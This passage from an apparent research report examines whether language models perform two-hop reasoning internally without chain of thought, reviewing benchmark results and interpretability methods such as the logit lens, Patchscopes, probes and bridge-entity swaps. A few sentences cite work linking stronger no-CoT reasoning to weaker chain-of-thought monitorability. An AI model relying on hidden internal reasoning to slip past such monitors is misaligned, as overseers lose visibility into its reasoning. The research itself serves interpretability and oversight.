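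In Gao's harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. That is 76 + 6 = 82, or lead. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong on both questions, but conceded that the market probably wasn't meant to allow solved examples in the prompt. Opus 4.5 could answer the uranium question correctly without them.

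The two versions differ in structure as well as difficulty. A model can recall uranium's number and Euler's age at the same time, because neither fact depends on the other, and then add them. By this report's definition the uranium question is not a two-hop question at all. To name the element, the model must finish the sum before it can start the last recall. Greenblatt wrote larger sets of both types:

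| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element with that sum as its atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 can almost always name the element with a given atomic number. Its accuracy therefore falls from 86% to 7% mostly because it has to recall the element last, from a number it has only just computed. We would expect this difficulty from Biran and colleagues' account, in which the second recall starts too late in the model's layers. The two sets of questions do not match exactly, since Greenblatt left atomic numbers out of the starting facts for the element questions. This difference probably explains little of the drop, because sums of an atomic number and an age were about as easy as the other sums.

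Models also did better at adding several recalled numbers than at chaining the same number of hops, though by a smaller margin than Greenblatt had expected. With six numbers to add, Gemini came within 10 of the right total on 75% of questions, where the median total was 288. A wrong sum can still be close to the right one, but in a chain, an atomic number that is off by one leads to the wrong element, and every later step starts from that element.

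### Newer models and better pretraining

Companies have since released successors to all of these models. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, is much better at multi-hop questions without chain of thought than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, published in September 2026, tested Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. It also made clear gains on tasks that require steps in sequence, including chained look-ups. The evaluators also estimated Astra's time horizon, a measure based on how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do. Their result agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which was based on mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, the same evaluators had forecast that models would not reach 30 minutes until the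 end of the decade.

Some of the improvement comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token $t_i$ that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that some architecture changes and lower perplexity after pretraining both improve a model's reasoning without chain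 of thought. The evidence collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also points to a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without chain of thought.

Architecture may matter for Astra in particular, which is a looped transformer according to press reports that draganover cites. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once, which would give the model more layers in which to do a second recall. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out a very large increase in depth, but even a doubling could help with a question that needs two recalls in a row.

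Balesni and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the gap between two-hop accuracy with and without chain of thought might be shrinking in frontier models, and later results support this. The results don't show what pretraining improves. A model with lower perplexity might recall facts in earlier layers, keep them available in more layers, or have had more training in combining them. It might also have memorised more direct links, although that would not help much with the question about rubidium and the Nobel Prize.

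## Finding the bridge entity in hidden states

A correct answer doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro derived the number 37 as an intermediate step between rubidium and Roger Martin du Gard. To look for such a step, researchers need a model with public parameters, so that they can record its hidden states, and a way to turn those states into something readable. Two common methods are the logit lens and Patchscopes. Both can miss a bridge entity that the hidden state encodes, and Patchscopes can also produce one that the state doesn't encode.

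### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies its last hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\right)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before multiplying by $W_U$. If "John" is among the most probable tokens for the hidden state at "Imagine", John Lennon may be decodable from that state.

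The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers gave reasonable guesses, and the later layers refined these into the final prediction. For example, after "model with 175", one intermediate guess was "million".

The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same output, but the lens would then return gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, the lens works because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve the meaning of each direction from layer to layer. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that different layers may represent the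 same feature differently. The tuned lens applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, before it converts the hidden state into words.

The logit lens can miss a bridge entity that the model represents in a form unlike its output vocabulary. It can also mislead because it scores single tokens, and most names have several. A high score for "John" could refer to Lennon or to any other John.

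### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed letting a model describe a hidden state in its own words. For the question about *Imagine*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and copy the hidden state at "Imagine" after one of the layers.
2. Transform the copy if necessary, for example when a different model will describe it.
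3. Start a second run on a prompt that lists a few entities with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x".
4. Replace the hidden state at "x" with the copy and let the model continue the text.

If the continuation describes John Lennon, he can be decoded from that hidden state. The second run receives only this one vector from the first, so the description cannot use any other information from the original prompt.

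Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the early layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama. The model described the hidden state at "Wales" as a country after the first three layers, as a royal title after layers 4 and 5, and as Diana herself after layer 6. The logit lens mostly fails in layers this early. It is a special case of Patchscopes in which the copied vector goes straight to the last layer, with no further computation.

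That further computation makes Patchscopes more expressive but less trustworthy. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the second run can add information that the copied hidden state did not contain. If the hidden state at "Imagine" represents only the song, the model could still recall who performed it during the second run and write "a song by John Lennon". Researchers would then find the bridge entity even though the model had not retrieved it while answering the question.

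The scoring can also be generous. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether they could extract facts about an entity, they inserted each hidden state at every layer of the second run in turn and counted a success if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens in any attempt. Patchscopes can also miss information. It did worse on hidden states from later layers, possibly because these are already turning into predictions of the next word.

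### Testing each hop in Llama 2

Before they built SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to test the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The dataset pairs each two-hop prompt with a one-hop prompt for its second fact, in this case "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

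For the first hop, they defined an internal recall score, which is the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name at the end of the phrase describing the entity ("the singer of 'Superstition'"). They then checked whether Stevie Wonder's score was higher in this prompt than in one that doesn't describe him, made by swapping either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the description had no effect on the score, a model would pass either test about half of the time. The relation swap is stricter, because a model could pass the song swap just by associating "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder.

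To check that the score measures recall, the researchers raised it artificially and tested whether the model became more likely to write the name after a comma, where it would fit naturally ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder"). In most middle and late layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the score usually made the name more likely.

For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder brings the model's answer to the two-hop prompt closer to its answer to the one-hop prompt. They measured the similarity of the two answers with a consistency score:

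$$\text{consistency} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2), \qquad H(q,p) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's next-token probabilities after the one-hop and two-hop prompts. The cross-entropy $H$ is large when one distribution gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the other, so a higher consistency score means more similar answers. The score compares the two-hop answer with the model's own one-hop answer rather than the correct answer, so the test still works when the model is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother was.

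Yang and colleagues then nudged the hidden state $x$ at the end of the description in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x\,\text{recall}(x)$$

If consistency rises as $\alpha$ increases from zero, they count this as evidence of the second hop. In a model with random parameters, consistency rises half the time. The table gives the highest rate each Llama 2 model reached at any layer.

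| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song swapped | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation swapped | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is substantial and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is weaker and does not. The smallest model passed both tests on the same prompt at most 46% of the time with the song swap and 38% with the relation swap, where chance is 25%. Multiplying the pass rates for the two tests gives about the same figures (0.71 × 0.64 is 45%, and 0.63 × 0.64 is 40%), so a prompt that passed the first-hop test was hardly more likely than others to pass the second.

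These averages combine question types with very different results. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the first-hop rate exceeded 80% for 34 of the 52 types with the song swap and for 38 with the relation swap. The second-hop rate exceeded 80% for only five. Questions about the anthem of the country with a given capital were among the strongest, passing both tests together in 66–82% of cases across all models and both kinds of swap. Questions about the president of the country with a given anthem passed the second-hop test in 82–89% of cases, though there were only 38 of them. The bridge entity in both types is a country, as in the SOCRATES questions that models answered best, which fits the fact-dependent reading.

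The second-hop test is stronger evidence than decoding alone because it changes the hidden state and measures the effect on the output. But it records only the direction of that effect, so a tiny rise in consistency counts as much as a large one. It also changes only one layer at a time, whereas Yang and colleagues expect two-hop reasoning to be spread over several layers and tokens, and they suggest their figures may be a lower bound.

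### Correct answers with no visible intermediate step

Yang and colleagues included prompts regardless of the model's answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick focused on two-hop questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly and for which it also gave both individual facts correctly when asked separately. If models always composed the two facts, the intermediate value should be easiest to find on these questions.

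They applied the logit lens at every layer to every token from the start of the input to where the answer begins. For each layer they recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate value's first token, which is 1 if that token is the most probable and 1/2 if it is the second most probable. The highest reciprocal rank at any layer measures how visible the intermediate step is.

In 82% of the examples, the highest reciprocal rank was either at least 0.5, meaning the intermediate step was visible, or below 0.1. Nearly every question that asked for a word's opposite in Spanish was in the high group, while nearly every question that asked for a film director's birth year was in the low group. Visibility could differ even between tasks with the same structure, such as "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double". How visible the intermediate step was in a task was only weakly related to the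 model's accuracy on that task ($r^2 = 0.22$).

Khandelwal and Pavlick link this difference to the geometry of the model's embeddings. An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model, and each token also has an output vector in the unembedding matrix. In some embedding spaces, a relation corresponds to a fixed shift. For example, adding the same vector to any country might lead to a point near its capital. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked whether a whole two-hop task could work like this:

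$$u(\text{answer}) \approx e(\text{input}) + t$$

Here $e$ is the average input embedding of, say, a film's title, $u$ is the output vector for the first token of the answer, and $t$ is a shift that is the same for every example of a task. They estimated $t$ from 100 examples and measured how well it predicted the output vectors for the rest. The better $t$ predicted these vectors for a task, the less visible the intermediate step was ($r^2 = 0.65$ over twelve tasks). Four other models gave similar results.

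This suggests a more general shortcut than a memorised link between one film and one year. If a single shift leads from films to roughly the right birth years, the model has a direct route it can use for many films. Such a route is plausible because a film's age narrows down when its director was born. But a correlation over twelve tasks doesn't show that the geometry determines which route the model takes.

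The model may also represent the director in a form that the lens can't decode, so failing to detect the director doesn't prove that it is absent. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and found broadly the same division between tasks, but a weaker link to geometry ($r^2 = 0.30$). They never mentioned a director in their prompts because they did not want to push the model towards composing. A model may be more likely to represent the director when the question names that relation, as Yang and colleagues' prompts do.

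Khandelwal and Pavlick used patching to test whether visible intermediate steps affected the model's answers. They took a hidden state from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of one word into German and inserted it into a run in which the model was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. The original answer became much less likely, and the Spanish word for the first word's opposite became more likely. So the hidden state contained the opposite itself, and the model used it to produce the Spanish answer. The effect was smaller for questions about the chief executive or headquarters of the company that makes a product. In general, patching had clearer effects on examples with a visible intermediate step than on those without one.

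### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model works through a chain one hop at a time, the bridge entity should become decodable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with two to four hops. Their main comparison included only questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it knew, which left 408 questions for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3.

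The table compares the earliest layers at which Patchscopes could decode two entities: the first bridge entity, read at the last token of the entity named in the question, and the answer, read at the last token of the whole question.

| Hops | Llama 3, first bridge entity | Llama 3, answer | GPT-J, first bridge entity | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | layer 4.4 | layer 8.4 |
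| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | layer 3.6 | layer 5.1 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | layer 5.4 | layer 9.5 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer was decodable at an earlier layer, on average, than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came before the answer on average in both Llama 3 and GPT-J. In GPT-J, the answer never came before the first bridge entity on average, but on four-hop questions it did come before the bridge entities that were decodable at the same final token.

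Many individual questions don't follow the averages. Liu and colleagues also looked at individual questions for which both the answer and the first bridge entity were decodable in Llama 3. The order was inverted, with the answer coming first, in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases.

Some of these early readings are probably noise. Patchscopes can produce almost random text from early layers, and this text may name a common country or city that happens to be correct. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of descriptions least similar to the question, once across the whole dataset and once within each question. The inversion on four-hop questions remained with both filters, but with the dataset-wide filter it was very small, with average layers of 5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the bridge entity.

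To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose a recall-and-extract account, which extends Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall to longer chains. Recall builds up from token to token as the model receives more of the question, as well as from layer to layer at a single token. Attention in later layers then extracts what is relevant to the answer. By the last token, the wording as a whole may suggest an answer before the model has worked out any bridge entity. For example, a question that mentions cricket and asks for a capital might bring up London. Liu and colleagues compare this early suggestion to intuition.

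They express the idea as a sum over the routes $\pi$ by which a model could reach an answer:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid \text{question})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \pi, \text{question})$$

A model can answer a multi-hop question by going through every hop or by recalling the answer directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes the first route 70% of the time and completes each hop with probability 0.8, and otherwise takes the direct route, which is right 30% of the time. On two-hop questions, the first route contributes 0.7 × 0.8², or about 45 percentage points of accuracy, and the direct route contributes 9. With four hops, the first route contributes only about 29 points, while the direct route still contributes 9. Direct recall therefore accounts for a larger share of the right answers on longer chains, even though the model uses it no more often.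 This could make two-hop questions look more orderly than four-hop ones.

On this account, working through the hops in order is only the most probable of several routes, and studies of two-hop questions have mistaken it for the whole mechanism. The inversion is evidence against a strict step-by-step view, in which the answer cannot appear until the bridge entity has formed, but it doesn't show that the model skipped the steps. The early answer could be one of many candidates, and the model may settle on it only after completing the chain.

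Liu and colleagues tested how much the early layers at the end of the question contribute to the output. They ran the model with random noise added to the named entity, then copied one internal value at a time from this run into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, copying values into the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than copying them at the named entity's position, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, it lowered the probability much less than copying at the named entity's position. Llama 3 shows the clearest inversion, so the answer that appears in its early layers may have little influence on its final output.

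### Present, used or supplied by the method

A model might recall John Lennon whenever it reads "Imagine", even if the question asks when the song came out. Decoding Lennon from the hidden state there therefore doesn't show that the model is using him to answer. Yang and colleagues' relation swap partly addresses this problem by testing whether recall depends on what the question says about the song. Only an intervention, such as their nudge or Khandelwal and Pavlick's patching, can show whether the recalled entity affects the answer.

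Researchers must also check that the information comes from the hidden state and not from the method used to read it. This problem first arose with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a hidden state. When a probe predicts correctly, it might be detecting the property in the hidden state, or it might have learned the task itself from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison they created a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. The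 difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The first probe can memorise random labels so well that its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo.

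Selectivity is hard to interpret because accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, so it is not a pure measure of memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random parameters. Researchers still use control tasks, but they adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to separate hidden states that led to a right answer from those that did not. A probe could do well just by identifying a state's position in the chain of thought and predicting the usual success rate there, so the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did better on the real labels than on the shuffled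 ones.

The logit lens and the basic form of Patchscopes are not trained, so they cannot memorise labels as a probe can. But Patchscopes passes the hidden state through a language model that has already learned many facts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the descriptions Patchscopes produces come from the model under inspection or from the model that writes them. They invented 200 people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained one copy of Llama 3 on these facts. They then used this copy to describe hidden states from another copy that had never learned the facts, so a faithful method should have scored zero. Patchscopes gave the right attribute in 24–50% of cases, depending on the attribute.

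Luck may explain part of this result, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes again had several attempts at each answer. However, the scores were about the same, at 18–47%, when the inspected model had learned the facts too. Whether it had learned them therefore made little difference to the descriptions.

In studies of two-hop questions, the same model usually answers the question and writes the description of the hidden state. This rules out descriptions based on facts that only another model knows, but the model could still complete the first hop during the second run, while writing the description. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered simple factual questions correctly 64% of the time from the original text alone, compared with 38% for Patchscopes on the same questions. A correct description may therefore show only that the hidden state identifies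 the song.

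## Changing the bridge entity inside the model

A hidden state can contain a bridge entity that the model never uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such an entity to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the entity by replacing it with another inside the model. The answer should change to match the new entity only if the model was using the original.

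### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They first used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the steps a model takes to reach a particular output.

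A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million units called features replace the neurons of the MLP sublayers. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For each prompt, the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns and adds a correction where its features don't reproduce the original's values. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, dropped the minor contributions, and grouped related features by hand.

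In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the output "Austin". A second path runs from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut both contribute to the answer on this prompt.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. To swap the bridge entity, they first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

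The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut presumably still favoured Austin, and the two-step path outweighed it. However, the researchers chose how strongly to intervene. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which is stronger than removing them, and replacements that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The swap therefore shows that Claude can look up the capital of whichever state is represented in its hidden states, but not how much each path contributes without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues present the case as proof that such a mechanism exists. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

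### The Jacobian lens

Drawing and labelling a graph for every prompt is slow. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a faster tool, the Jacobian lens, and used it to swap bridge entities in many prompts.

The logit lens treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the last one. The Jacobian lens first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to it. To find this correction, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in a hidden state at one layer changes the final hidden states at the same position and at all later positions. A matrix of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over token positions and over 1,000 text samples similar to pretraining data:

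$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

Here $x^{\ell}_{t}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $x^{\text{final}}_{t'}$ is the final hidden state at position $t'$. To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then converts the result into token probabilities as usual:

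$$\text{lens}(x^\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,x^\ell)\right)$$

This formula writes hidden states as columns, so the unembedding matrix $W_U$ stands on the left. If $J_\ell$ left every hidden state unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. The average over many prompts matters because a hidden state's effect in a single prompt depends on the task in that prompt. Averaging identifies the words that the hidden state tends to make the model output across many contexts, including words that the model won't output for the current prompt.

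The choice of lens can change the apparent order of the steps. On one prompt with the bridge entity Mars and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only word fragments in the lower layers. The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final output, showed "red" from a layer about 38% of the way through the model. Researchers using only the tuned lens could easily conclude that the model had skipped Mars.

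The Jacobian lens's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. A bridge entity that first appears in the lens's output at 40% of the model's depth may therefore have formed earlier.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The bridge entity, "spider", appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers.

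In each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, which is the direction in which a hidden state must move to make the model more likely, on average, to say that token now or later. To replace the spider, the researchers took the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and calculated how much of each the hidden state $x$ contained. They then exchanged the two amounts, $c_{\text{spider}}$ and $c_{\text{ant}}$:

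$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (c_{\text{ant}} - c_{\text{spider}})\,v_{\text{spider}} + (c_{\text{spider}} - c_{\text{ant}})\,v_{\text{ant}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hidden state contains 4 units of the spider vector and 0.5 units of the ant vector. The swap subtracts 3.5 units of the spider vector and adds 3.5 units of the ant vector, leaving 0.5 units of spider and 4 of ant. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. The researchers made this swap at every token position, and Claude answered "6".

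The method defines lens vectors by the words they make a model output, so some effect on the output is built in. For the ant vector, that effect is to make the word "ant" more likely. But to produce "6", later layers have to use the ant as the subject of the second hop and retrieve its number of legs.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts with known bridge entities, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most probable output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, chance could explain part of the difference between Haiku and the other two. A random disturbance would seldom produce the one answer that fits the replacement, so these rates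 are strong evidence that the models often use the bridge entity. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

A swap can also show that a model is not using something it represents. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. This works like a two-hop question, with Spanish as the bridge entity. Swapping Spanish for French inside the model changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect and the model kept writing in Spanish. The lens showed the name of the language about as often in both tasks, so decoding alone would have missed this difference. The pattern held across eight passages.

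Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on this work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues also emphasise that swaps change answers that require inference but do not affect routine text prediction. They call swapping the contents of a system's reasoning in this way "a dream for neuroscientists".

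### An answer hidden in the bridge vector

The spider swap might change the answer without a second hop. Spiders and the number eight often occur together, so the spider vector might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the ant vector a little of the vector for "6". Replacing one with the other would then insert the new answer directly.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the bridge entities (spider for ant) or the answers (8 for 6) over different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only because it carried a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 points on a scale from 0 (the model's first layer) to 100 (its last). The model therefore typically uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer. This comparison covers only successful swaps, and the two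 depths may still coincide for some prompts. But it measures when the model uses each entity, whereas Liu and colleagues' work on layer order in Llama 3 and GPT-J mainly measured when each one becomes readable.

The researchers also made the same edit in several prompts about France. When they replaced France with China inside the model, Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. The answer changed with the question, which suggests that the China vector did not simply insert a fixed answer such as "Beijing". Because these prompts name France, they test only the equivalent of the second hop, retrieving a fact about an entity that is already present.

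A calculation shows most clearly that a value's position in the chain matters. To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 inside Sonnet 4.5 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In both cases, the model applied the remaining steps to the inserted number.

In Opus 4.5, the researchers also changed each number at one layer at a time to find where it affects the answer. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, changing 42 only at around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. Each step could therefore affect the next one only in a narrow range of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place in a form that the lens vectors don't describe.

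### Which part of the representation matters

Lens vectors might be one of several equally effective ways to change a bridge entity. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each bridge entity without the lens. For China, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the bridge entities, which left a direction specific to China that they used as a probe.

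They split each probe into the best approximation they could build from 25 lens vectors and the remainder. The approximation typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance. They then used each part to swap bridge entities in 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer fits the replacement |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the entities' names | 60% |
| The part of the probe built from lens vectors | 61% |
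| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the lens part held at its normal values | 6% |

The small part accounts for nearly all of the probe's effect on the answer. The rest of the probe still changes the answer in 28% of trials, apparently because later layers use it to rebuild the entity in lens form. When the researchers prevented this by clamping the relevant lens amounts (holding them at their pre-swap values), the rate fell to 6%.

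Given this result, a probe trained to detect China could succeed by relying on the 85–90% of the variance that has little direct effect on the answer. The probe would correctly show that the hidden state contains information about China, but researchers who then edited that part of the hidden state would find that the answer seldom changed. They might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the bridge entity.

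### Removing intermediate steps

Researchers can also remove the bridge entity instead of replacing it, and see whether the model fails. A failure is easy to misread as evidence that the removed neurons held the relevant knowledge. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B to zero while it answered multiple-choice questions about capitals. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital, and zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relies on.

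Yavuz also tested two-hop questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the first-hop question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the final position of the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the bridge entity, Simba, to the right answer. Random neurons never had this effect. However, values copied from an unrelated two-hop question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer. Yavuz concludes that part of the effect is disruption that doesn't require the matching bridge entity. This objection applies less to the spider swap, which leads to a new answer that the researchers predicted.

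Gurnee and colleagues' own removal test is broader. At each token position, and across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens vectors. They kept the vectors for any token among the ten most probable outputs, so that they would disturb the intermediate steps and not the answer. Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly all of the two-hop questions right, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when they removed the vectors over the widest range of layers.

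Even the heaviest removal hardly affected the model's scores on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, classifying sentiment or finding answers in a given text, so the model had not broken down generally. The removal changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less than on two-hop questions. It also harmed performance on mathematics problems less when the model could write out its steps, as expected if the written steps replace the removed intermediate results.

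The collapse is still weaker evidence of composition than the swaps are. The same removal lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The model may have become worse at recalling single facts, which would lower two-hop accuracy even if it could still combine them. Ten vectors are also a large share of the roughly 25 that the lens typically finds active at one position and layer. Dehaene and colleagues point out that several active vectors often describe a single object, so there are even fewer separate ideas. Removing the ten strongest vectors may delete the bridge entity along with most of the other context the model needs.

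### When a swap fails

Between 30% and 46% of the swaps in the 50 two-hop prompts did not produce the expected answer. The model may have used a shortcut in those cases, as it partly does for Dallas and Austin. It may also have used the bridge entity in a form that the lens vectors don't capture, or the swap may have been too weak.

A larger set of swaps like the one from France to China suggests that the last two explanations matter. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 192 trials across 16 types of prompt. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. In most failures, the original answer still ranked first, but the new one often appeared lower in the ranking. Swaps failed mainly when the lens had detected the original entity only weakly.

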